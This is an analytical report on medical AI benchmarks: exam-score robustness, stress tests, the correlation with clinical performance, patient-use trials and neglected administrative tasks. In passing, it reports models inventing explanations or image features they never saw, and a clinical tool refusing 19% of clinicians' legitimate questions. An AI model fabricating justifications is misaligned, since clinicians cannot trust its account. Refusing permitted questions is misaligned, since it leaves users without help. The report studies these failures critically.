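On M-ARC, models did poorly compared with physicians and were overconfident in their answers. These models included o1, which leads the Vals AI ranking on MedQA. The comparison with physicians makes this stronger evidence than a fall in the models' scores alone. However, M-ARC deliberately targets a suspected weakness of models, so the gap doesn't show how often such cases occur in a clinic.

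*MedEinst* (2026) applies the same idea to choosing between similar diagnoses, and analyzes errors by DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-5. Sometimes a model's reasoning omitted the finding that should have decided the case, or included it but still settled on the most likely diagnosis. More advanced models such as GPT-5 tended to invent a mechanism that made the finding fit the wrong diagnosis. Longer reasoning can therefore make this kind of mistake harder to notice, because the explanation is plausible.

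Pan and colleagues ran a much harsher test. They took MedQA questions that a model had answered correctly and had a program rework them over up to five rounds, for example by adding a distracting story or a misleading hint. The program chose each change based on the model's earlier replies. Even the most resistant model eventually got most of these questions wrong. This is a worst-case measure, since the program kept trying until it found an error or ran out of rounds. Human candidates would also do worse if an examiner could keep rewriting a question until they got it wrong.

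### The stress tests by Gu and colleagues

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, contains the most detailed set of alterations. The 2025 preprint describes six stress tests on questions that come with medical images. Most are from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, and pair a short case description with X-rays, skin photographs, tissue slides or other images.

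Gu and colleagues first removed the images from the questions. They then did the same with 175 NEJM questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image. Many of these consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without images.

| Model | NEJM, with | NEJM, without | JAMA, with | JAMA, without | Image essential, with | Image essential, without |
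|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

The case description often contains enough to make the diagnosis, which can explain the high scores without images on the full NEJM and JAMA sets. A high JAMA score is therefore poor evidence that a model can read images. The 175 selected questions are more revealing, because GPT-5 scored 37.7% on them without images, while guessing among five options would score 20%.

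Gu and colleagues also tested where those extra 18 points came from by replacing the wrong options one by one with irrelevant options from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's score fell in steps from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level of chance, once all four wrong options had been replaced. The right answer was still in the list, so the extra points must have depended on the original group of options. The model may have recognised the group from its training data, or the wrong options may have hinted at the right one.

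When the images were included, the same replacements raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. The images and right answers had not changed, so making the wrong options easier to dismiss can by itself raise a score by almost 25 points.

Gu and colleagues also replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown". Without images, GPT-5's score rose by about five points, which is what a guesser would gain from four options instead of five. GPT-5 evidently tended to rule out "Unknown", even though that was the honest answer when the image was missing. However, the prompt put some pressure on the models to guess by telling them to reply only with an option. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions, more because it often refused to choose than because it lacked knowledge.

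Shuffling the answer options lowered scores less than the paper's summary suggests. Without images, GPT-5 fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a net loss of ten questions out of 175. By the paired test described earlier, that loss would be significant only if shuffling had changed whether GPT-5 answered correctly on 26 questions or fewer, and a model that is largely guessing would probably change on more. With images, GPT-5 rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also improved slightly. These results are not evidence that answer order affected the leading models much when they had the full question.

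For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's score dropped from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that models link images to learned answers instead of interpreting them. But a model that ignored the new image and repeated its old answers would have scored close to zero on the questions it first got right. GPT-5 chose the new answer about half the time, so it was using the images to some extent. The new images may also have been harder to interpret, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

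In the last test, the team asked the models for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions, which lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini. The team found that some explanations supported right answers with features that weren't in the image, and others described images the model had never received. Some of the published examples come from asking GPT-5 to justify an answer it had already given. These show that a doctor couldn't use the explanation to check the answer, though they don't necessarily reveal how GPT-5 reached it.

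Gu and colleagues combine the other five tests into a robustness score, which is hard to interpret. A model loses points if its accuracy falls when the image is missing, and also if it scores above chance without the image on questions that require one. A model that used images exactly as it should would do badly on the first measure and well on the second, so the individual test results are more useful than their average.

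### Do newer models do better?

The newest model in the study, GPT-5, was ten months old by June 2026, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.5. In a rerun of the public part of the evaluation, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 79 out of 100, compared with 69 for the earlier best. This increase may mean that newer models have overcome much of the problem.

The rerun used VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about radiology images, and measured ordinary accuracy with every image included and nothing altered. The earlier scores on this set measure the same thing. The preprint reports 67.9% for GPT-5 on the unaltered questions. Wizwand's *Medical Visual Question Answering on VQA_RAD (Pass@1)*, a February 2026 page of collected results, lists 69.0% for GPT-5.2 and 74.5% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro therefore leads Gemini 3.0 Pro by less than half as much as it leads the "earlier best".

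The three percentages correspond to 306, 311 and 336 correct answers out of 451, the size of the standard test set. If the rerun used all 451 questions, the ten-point gain is about 3.4 standard errors and almost certainly real. The lead over Gemini 3.0 Pro is about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance. Contamination could also have helped, because the questions are easy to obtain. Inspect Evals' *VQA-RAD* offers them in a free package that runs the test with one command.

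VQA-RAD is also one of the less demanding image benchmarks. Gu and colleagues had clinicians rate widely used question sets, and the clinicians judged that VQA-RAD depends on its images but requires little reasoning. They rated the NEJM questions high on both image dependence and reasoning. The rerun therefore shows that GPT-5.5 Pro is better than GPT-5 at simple questions about scans. No one has tested whether it still guesses when the image is missing or still depends on weak answer options. That would require repeating the alterations on the NEJM questions.

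### How much of the exam result survives?

Most of a top MedQA score probably reflects real medical knowledge. Models do about as well on new exams as on old ones, and the strongest reasoning models keep most of their score when the instructions change. It is mainly older or smaller models that strongly favor certain answer letters, or lose many points when the prompt is reworded or when "none of the other answers" is correct. The stress tests on images are only indirectly relevant to MedQA, which has no images, but their lesson about weak answer options applies to any multiple-choice test.

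Some faults persist in more recent models. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek on clinical cases with added noise, emotional language or contradictions. In 5 of 40 cases, a contradiction led GPT-5 to reverse a correct judgement while the other three models kept theirs. Judgements of urgency were steadier, with all four models changing only about 5% of them. GPT-5's invented explanations in *MedEinst* are a related weakness, since the model also failed there to give a conflicting finding its proper weight.

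Qwen3.5-122B's 30-point drop is the largest effect in a 2026 model, but strict marking may account for much of it, and Lasik and colleagues tested no flagship commercial models. None of these experiments tested GPT-5.5 or any newer model on altered questions. A score of 96% from one of the current leading models is good evidence that it can recognise the right answer among four options in a typical, fully described case. It is much weaker evidence that the model would produce that answer without seeing the options, or change its answer when one finding doesn't fit.

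## Do exam scores predict how well a model does clinical work?

Across a wide range of models, exam scores predict clinical results moderately well. A model that scores far higher than another on MedQA will usually also do better on questions about diagnosis and treatment. Exam scores are less predictive of how well a model talks to patients or finds information in notes, and the score differences among the leading models are too small to predict anything.

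### The correlation across 85 models

Kim and Yoon (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Questioning Our Questions*. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies, each of which had tested at least three models on the same clinical task. For each task, they compared the models' ranking on the task with their ranking on MedQA. They then averaged the Spearman rank correlations, giving larger studies more weight, and got 0.59.

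They also report Kendall's tau, which is easier to interpret. Tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. MedQA's tau was 0.52, so, ties aside, the model with the higher MedQA score did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Of the 15 benchmarks examined, MedQA was the best predictor of clinical work, but its lead was small. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with clinical work, and the model with the higher GSM8K score would be the better one clinically in about 73% of pairs. Much of MedQA's predictive power therefore probably comes from measuring general capability.

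The correlation also varied with the type of task. The last column below is calculated from tau.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Spearman correlation with MedQA | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Information extraction | 13 | 0.28 | 60% |

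Exam scores correlate most weakly with performance on information extraction, the category that includes phenotype extraction. Extraction requires a model to read a note closely and return every relevant item, which a four-option question doesn't test. However, the correlation of 0.28 is based on 13 tasks with three or four models in each. Its standard error is roughly 0.17, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6.

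### What the studies counted as clinical work

Multiple-choice tests supplied 66% of the results that Kim and Yoon describe as real-world clinical performance. Board exams and quizzes supplied 39%, so part of the correlation is between one exam and another. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with results on board exam questions but 0.54 with results on clinical vignettes, which are short descriptions of a patient. The correlation varied less with format, at 0.60 for multiple-choice tests and 0.55 for answers rated by clinicians.

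Kim and Yoon were also missing 42.4% of the medical benchmark scores, which they filled in with a statistical model that estimated each from the scores available. This affects the MedQA result less than that percentage suggests, because they had actual MedQA scores for 129 of the 138 models in their benchmark data. They had scores for fewer than half of the models on each of the six medical subjects in MMLU. Without the estimates, MedQA's correlation was 0.60, and two MMLU subjects, clinical knowledge and medical genetics, had slightly higher correlations. The evidence that MedQA is the best predictor is therefore weaker than the evidence for the size of its correlation.

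Some of the noise comes from the studies. They compared an average of only 3.6 models per task. With three models, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and one lucky result can move it from one value to the next. Many studies also gave only a product name, such as ChatGPT, so Kim and Yoon had to infer the version from the date. Errors like these usually weaken a correlation, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.59.

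The comparison with other benchmarks is not quite fair. Medical benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.79 on average, but those correlations are calculated across dozens of models, from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

Kim and Yoon also combined the results into one estimate of each model's clinical ability. Several versions of GPT-4 ranked above the average for doctors. But the small model Llama 3.1 8B ranked above the far more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kim and Yoon warn that Llama's position is uncertain because few comparisons connect it to the other models.

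### Why the correlation says little about the leaders

The studies in the meta-analysis appeared between January 2023 and January 2025, and just over half of the results came from OpenAI's GPT models. Kim and Yoon note that the data do not include newer models trained to reason before answering. The models in the data had very different exam scores. For example, GPT 3.5 and GPT 4o are almost 30 points apart on MedQA in the Vals AI ranking, and models that far apart probably also differ on most clinical tasks.

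Today's leaders are less than a point apart, and a correlation shrinks when the range of scores does. Height predicts success at basketball across the whole population, for instance, but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. A standard formula estimates the effect. If r is the correlation in the wide group, and u is the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the wide one, the correlation in the narrow group is about

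r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

Suppose the older models' MedQA scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. The top ten models in the Vals AI ranking have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so u, the ratio of the two, is about 0.02. With r at 0.59, the expected correlation among those ten is about 0.01. The expected correlation is about 0.18 for a group of strong models with more varied scores, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

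These figures are rough because the formula assumes that clinical performance rises in a straight line with exam scores and varies by the same amount at every score. The real value for the top ten is probably even lower, because the differences between their scores could be sampling error. These models may still differ in how well they do clinical work, but their MedQA scores can't show whether they do.

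### The gap between knowledge tests and practice tests

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Bang, 2025) compares scores on exams with scores on tests that resemble clinical work. It reviews 39 medical benchmarks and classifies 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and 3 as a mixture. The best models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests. The review puts the gap at 39 to 45 percentage points and calls it "definitive evidence" that exams are misleading proxies for clinical competence.

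The numbers don't support such a strong claim. The gap of 39 to 45 points comes from subtracting the lowest practice score, 45%, from both ends of the knowledge range. Subtracting the highest practice score, 69%, gives a gap of 15 to 21 points. The review's table also has lower knowledge scores than its summary: 78.6% for MedQA, 72.4% for MedMCQA and 69.2% for a Spanish exam set. The Spanish score is slightly below the 69.7% for MedAgentBench, a practice test of tasks in a simulated health record system.

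The scores also come from different models and measure different things. GPT-4 earned the MedQA score, Claude 3.5 the MedAgentBench score and o3 the 60% on HealthBench. HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, awards points for meeting criteria written by physicians, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were right.

Some practice tests are harder than the exams. The lowest practice score is 45.8%, on DiagnosisArena, which uses difficult cases from leading medical journals. According to Bang, practising physicians averaged 20% on the same cases. The model scored more than twice as high as the physicians, so its low score isn't evidence that it is worse at practice than at exams.

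The review's most alarming figure, 40% to 50% accuracy on safety, comes from one benchmark, but the review's own table lists an average of 54.7% across six models for that benchmark. Bang rates the certainty of comparisons between benchmarks as low, and that rating describes the evidence better than the conclusion does.

An experiment by Johri and colleagues (2025), which Bang cites, is more informative because it changed the format of the task. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% in conversations where the information came out over several turns. This is evidence that part of the gap is real and comes from having to collect the facts, which exam questions don't require.

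### General-purpose models against tools made for doctors

If exam scores predict clinical usefulness, systems should rank similarly on an exam and on questions from practising doctors. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested three general-purpose models and two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI (the assistant built into a widely used clinical reference work). They used 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench prompts.

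*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, the version that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026, repeated these tests with newer models and added 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its private GPT service during their work. Twelve US clinicians marked the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three clinicians scoring each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The study also included the AI summaries that appear in Google searches.

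| System | MedQA, 2025 version | HealthBench, 2025 version | Clinicians' questions, 2026 version (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 96.2% | 97.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini | 94.6% | 90.5% | 3.62 |
| Claude | 91.4% | 87.7% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overviews | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The 2025 columns are for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The clinicians marked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

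The general-purpose models did better than the two clinical products in all three stages, and all 12 clinicians ranked them higher. The order within each group changed between stages. In the 2026 version, GPT-5.2 led on HealthBench, but Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the clinicians' questions. With only five systems, even the consistent difference between the groups is modest evidence, because the same two systems would finish last one time in ten if the clinicians' ranking were unrelated to MedQA.

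MedQA also understated some differences. In the 2025 version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat OpenEvidence by less than two points on MedQA, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), but by 13 points on HealthBench. Two systems that tie on the exam may therefore differ in how useful their answers are.

UpToDate may have scored lowest on the clinicians' questions because it refused to answer 19% of them, compared with 1% to 3% for the three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence. If each refusal received the lowest mark, UpToDate's average on the questions it did answer would be about 3.7, the same as the highest-scoring systems.

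The clinicians' written comments on low-scoring answers, which exclude refusals, fit that explanation. The team counted 20 faults for UpToDate, 21 for GPT-5.2 and 19 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 52 for OpenEvidence. Comments were optional, so the counts are only a rough guide, but they suggest that UpToDate may have scored below the general-purpose models on MedQA for different reasons than it did in the clinicians' ratings.

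OpenEvidence's main problem was how it presented information. It averaged 2.84 for clarity, the lowest of any system, and received 13 of the 18 comments about disorganised answers. Multiple-choice questions can't detect that weakness. The comments also recorded 12 cases where OpenEvidence left out information important for safety, compared with two to four for each general-purpose model. However, the clinicians' formal flags for harmful content did not differ significantly between the systems.

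The journal's reviewers raised several objections to the study:

- OpenAI created HealthBench, an OpenAI model did the grading, and another OpenAI model came first. The team replaced the grader with a panel of three models from different companies and added the clinicians' marking. One reviewer pointed out that the panel's models were also contestants, and the team agreed to treat the clinicians' marks as the main evidence.
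- The team typed questions into the clinical products' websites but reached the general-purpose models through programming interfaces, where it controlled the settings. The products offered no such interface.
- MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The clinicians' questions were private, which largely answers this objection.
- Two clinical products are too few to support conclusions about specialised tools in general. The team removed its comparisons between the two groups. Another reviewer noted that a specialised model had narrowly beaten the best general-purpose one on NOHARM, a benchmark of clinical safety.
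- The study did not measure cost, speed or the quality of citations, all of which matter to a doctor choosing a tool.

The choice of questions may also have favoured the general-purpose models, because the clinicians had typed these questions into a GPT service, presumably expecting it to handle them well. The clinicians agreed about which systems were better overall but much less about individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the averages are more reliable than any single mark.

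### What happens when a patient uses the model

In all of these tests, a researcher or a program gave the model its question and collected the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people do this instead. They gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

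Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The study randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, such as a web search.

When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

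Some of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because people left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the team read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user supplied the missing details later in only seven of those. Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when given the full scenario and most often in conversation, although its lead in conversation was within the margin of error.

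The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The rest of the loss came when people chose their final answers, which included a relevant condition only about half as often as their conversations did. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions users chose, 39% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the suggestions.

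Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions to see whether exam scores could have predicted people's results when using the models. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but overall their scores were largely unrelated to those results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

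That analysis could have missed a weak relationship because it covered only three models, and with about 24 questions per scenario, each exam score has a standard error of around seven points. But the difference between how well the models did on their own and how well people did using them is far too large for the small sample to explain.

Simulated patients didn't predict the results with real people either. When a language model played the patient, the conversations led to a relevant condition being identified in 60.7% of cases, far more often than when people did. The simulated patients also did well on different scenarios than people did. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how much it will help real ones and miss the cases where it doesn't help.

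A test without a human user measures what a model can do with the information it receives, but not whether someone would understand and follow its answer. Such a test probably overstates how well a chatbot would advise the public. The problem may remain even when the user has medical training. Bean and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

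The finding applies less directly to work that involves no conversation. A program that extracts phenotypes from a clinic letter receives the whole letter, so it doesn't rely on a patient to type in every symptom. A test without a user can measure the extraction fairly, but it can't show whether the person who checks the output will notice a wrong code.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and the participants imagined being ill. Newer models might ask better questions or give clearer advice, but higher exam scores alone would not show that they do.

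### A minimum requirement or a poor guide?

A low exam score is a useful warning that a model may do clinical work poorly. A model that often picks the wrong treatment from four options is unlikely to suggest the right one without them, and Kim and Yoon found the strongest correlation for treatment. The models in the Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues also needed medical knowledge to name relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, even though their users didn't benefit from it.

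Anyone using an exam as a minimum requirement should still check why a model failed. An automatic cut-off would have rejected Command R+, which failed the Vals AI version of MedQA, apparently because of formatting. Yet a model of the same name found a relevant condition in 90.8% of cases when Bean and colleagues gave it the full scenarios.

A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is ready for use. It doesn't show whether the model asks for missing facts, organises its answer clearly or helps the person using it. None of these studies supports OpenEvidence's claim that a single point on the exam matters.

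Replacing the exams with other benchmarks won't automatically help. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked 53 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria and found a "profound disconnect from clinical practice" across the field. Many of the benchmarks also did not test whether a model handles altered inputs or recognises when it is uncertain.

As a minimum requirement, MedQA now excludes hardly any leading model, since recent ones score far above the pass mark.

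## Which clinical tasks do current benchmarks leave out?

Medical benchmarks mostly test whether a model can answer a question. Hospital staff also write notes, assign billing codes, sort referrals and search old records, but until recently researchers seldom tested models on these tasks.

### What researchers have tested

Bedi and colleagues (JAMA, 2025) systematically reviewed 519 studies of language models in health care published between January 2022 and February 2024. Of these, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, typically with licensing exam questions, and 19.5% tested diagnosis. Four studies covered taking clinical notes, three covered referrals, one covered billing codes and one covered writing prescriptions (0.2% each for the last two). Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care.

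The share using real data has grown since then. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 studies up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,704 (37%) used exam-style tasks and 1,857 (40%) used simulated cases. The two reviews chose and sorted studies differently, so the rise from 5% to 23% is approximate. At least a quarter of the studies also had a sample size below 30. With 30 cases, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

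### A list of clinical work

Finding the gaps requires a list of what clinicians and hospitals do. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, started from the tasks in the JAMA review, drafted a taxonomy with a clinician's help, and showed it to 29 clinicians from 14 specialties. The clinicians put 96.7% of the subcategories under the intended heading and rated the coverage at 4.21 out of 5. After their comments, the list grew from 98 tasks to 121, in 22 subcategories and five categories. The 96.7% is evidence that the headings are clear, but the rating and the 23 added tasks are better guides to whether the list is complete.

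| Category | Examples of tasks | Benchmarks | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | Differential diagnosis, drug interactions, calculations | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Clinical note generation | Progress notes, discharge summaries, operative reports | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Patient communication and education | Replies to messages, medication instructions | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Medical research assistance | Screening patients for trials, analysing trial data | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
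| Administration and workflow | Billing codes, referrals, scheduling | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

The team found 19 usable benchmarks, adapted five more from existing datasets and built 13 new ones, 12 of them from health records. Every subcategory now has at least one benchmark, but 15 of the 22 have only one. With 37 benchmarks for 121 tasks, many tasks probably still have none. Administration had the largest gap. For routine work such as sorting referrals, the team had to build private datasets with Stanford's hospital system.

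All nine models, released in 2024 and early 2025, did worst on administration. Some of the difference may come from the scoring. Language models graded the written notes and most of the patient messages on a five-point scale, with average ratings from 3.4 to 5.0. Four of the five administrative benchmarks require an exact match, so a nearly correct answer scores zero.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) collects existing datasets of real clinical text. It has 87 tasks in nine languages, including 35 in English, 16 in Chinese and 14 in Spanish. Of these tasks, 68 come from health records and case reports, and 19 come from online consultations between patients and doctors. Wu, Gu and colleagues describe phenotype extraction as an important task that large evaluations have neglected.

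Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* contrasts a top score of 44.8% on BRIDGE with a score of 92 on medical exams. The two scores are not on the same scale because a BRIDGE score averages tasks with different metrics, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The 44.8% is therefore not the share of answers the model got right, and there is no human score to compare it with. In the 2025 version, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.6 at judging whether one statement follows from another but 9.9 at normalization and coding, which means matching text to standard codes.

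Unfamiliar instructions also explain part of the low average. When Wu and colleagues added five solved examples to the prompt, 51 of 52 models improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5. The examples probably showed it what the data's labellers counted as an answer and how to format it, since five examples can't have taught it much medicine.

### Why researchers neglect these tasks

Exams are easy to reuse because an exam board has already paid experts to write the questions and agree on the answers, and a short script can mark multiple-choice answers. A benchmark made from patient records has none of these advantages.

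Privacy law is the first obstacle. In the United States, HIPAA limits how hospitals can share records that identify patients, so researchers must remove identifying details, restrict access to the data, or both. Bedi, Cui and colleagues keep 14 of their 37 datasets private. This makes it harder for developers to train models on the questions, but Warner and colleagues object that it also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests.

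The restrictions also delay results for new models. Wu and colleagues ran the commercial models through their hospitals' secure cloud accounts and left out o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because of limits on access and resources. The project's public ranking, *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, 2025), listed 107 models by April 2026. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, led with a score of 46.7. The commercial models near the top were old ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the ranking doesn't show what the best models can do.

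Checking a clinical benchmark takes a lot of expert time. For EHRNote-ChatQA, a benchmark of questions about hospital discharge summaries, 11 physicians and a nurse spent three weeks checking 16,072 questions and answers, or about 1,340 per person. There were too few experts for a second person to check each one.

Many clinical questions also have more than one right answer, a problem that exam questions avoid by listing the options. If a doctor asks about a patient's history of heart trouble, one colleague might list every admission and another only the current diagnosis and drugs. Physicians who reviewed 100 questions from BRIE, a benchmark of questions about long patient records, accepted at least one additional interpretation for 87 of them.

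### Finding facts in long records

A doctor admitting a patient to hospital has to learn the patient's history quickly, often from hundreds of notes. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRIE, a benchmark based on this task. It has 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and reference answers using facts extracted from the earlier notes, and physicians checked them.

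One question asks about the most recent urinary tract infection of a patient admitted with a kidney infection. A good answer names the bacterium, *Klebsiella aerogenes*, the antibiotics that work against it, and the earlier treatment with ertapenem followed by ciprofloxacin. Given the patient's most recent notes, the model confused separate admissions and left out the bacterium. When a search step first picked out the relevant passages, Claude Opus 4.7 found all of these details.

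BRIE has two main scores. Fact recall is the share of the reference facts that appear in the model's answer, and fact precision is the share of the model's facts that appear in the reference. If the reference has five facts and the model gives eight, four of which match, recall is 4/5 = 0.80 and precision is 4/8 = 0.50.

With the most recent notes as input, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall at 0.78, followed by three open models at about 0.74, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.73 and GPT 5.4 at 0.72. Opus had a precision of only 0.43, but most of the extra material was true. In a sample of 50 questions, the patient's record supported 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers. At that rate, about 7% of answers with nine facts would include at least one the record doesn't support, assuming errors are independent.

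Omissions were much more common, and a doctor can't spot a missing fact without rereading the record. Recall fell by 0.12 on average when a question required information from several encounters. It fell by 0.16 when the oldest relevant fact was more than 180,000 tokens back, partly because some of those notes no longer fit in the model's input.

The true omission rate is probably lower than these scores suggest. Cahoon and colleagues wrote separate reference answers for the additional readings of the 87 questions and gave each model its best score. Average recall rose by 0.12. This method is generous, because the best of several scores will be higher even if the model's answer wasn't based on that reading. Recall also counts every fact equally, so leaving out a minor detail lowers the score as much as leaving out a drug allergy. The benchmark excludes patients with fewer than 100 notes, so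 the results don't apply to someone with a short history.

*EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can also identify the evidence for its answers. It has 967 conversations, each about one to five discharge summaries from a single patient. A conversation might start with the symptoms that led to the admission, then move on to the test results and whether the same symptoms caused the next admission. After each answer, the model must choose the smallest set of note sections that fully supports it. The questions about the patient and the questions about evidence both have five options, and a program marks the chosen letter.

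| Model | Answers correct | Evidence correct | Both correct | Whole conversation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 87.4% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 97.9% | 93.2% | 91.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 95.9% | 79.0% | 76.5% | 17.4% |

The best models are close to saturating the answering task, but all 24 models tested scored lower on citing the evidence, by 22 points on average. Some of that gap may come from errors in the key. Experts corrected 5.3% of the options marked right for evidence, compared with 1.3% for answers, and a single reviewer may have missed more. The scoring is also strict, since a model that picks every necessary section plus one unnecessary section gets no credit.

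The low scores for whole conversations are less alarming than they sound, because a small error rate adds up over many questions. A conversation has about 8.3 pairs of questions, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview answers both questions in a pair correctly 91.7% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would complete 0.917^8.3, or about 49%, of conversations without a mistake, which is close to the actual 52%.

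Kim and colleagues report that models answered 83.3% of questions correctly after a right answer and 74.9% after a wrong one, and they conclude that errors carry over from one question to the next. But some patients have more confusing records than others, and that alone would make errors cluster.

### Assigning diagnosis and billing codes

Hospitals translate each stay into codes for insurers and statistics. For diagnoses, they now usually use the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10). If a note describes type 2 diabetes that has caused stage 3 kidney disease, the right codes in the US version are E11.22 for the diabetes with its complication and N18.30 for the stage of kidney disease.

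The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's codes that are right) with recall (the share of the right codes that the model returns). If TP is the number of right codes returned, FP the number of wrong codes returned and FN the number of right codes missed, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A model that returned N18.30 but coded the diabetes as E11.9, diabetes without complications, would have one correct code, one incorrect code and one missed code, and would score 2/4 = 0.5. It would get no credit for recognising the diabetes.

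The nine models in MedHELM scored between 0.19 and 0.35 on coding real hospital notes. Coding was also one of the weakest areas in BRIDGE. On CodiEsp, a Spanish dataset, the top five models in the April 2026 ranking scored 12 to 16 out of 100 for diagnosis codes and less than 5 for procedure codes.

Much of the difficulty seems to be remembering the codes. Wu and colleagues suggest that many models lack a built-in mapping from diseases to codes. Models do far better when they only have to recognise a code's meaning from a list of options. In Warner and colleagues' tests, large open models averaged 94.5% on the easy part of MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test about medical codes. A hospital could give the model a searchable code list, so a test without one partly measures recall that the model wouldn't need in practice.

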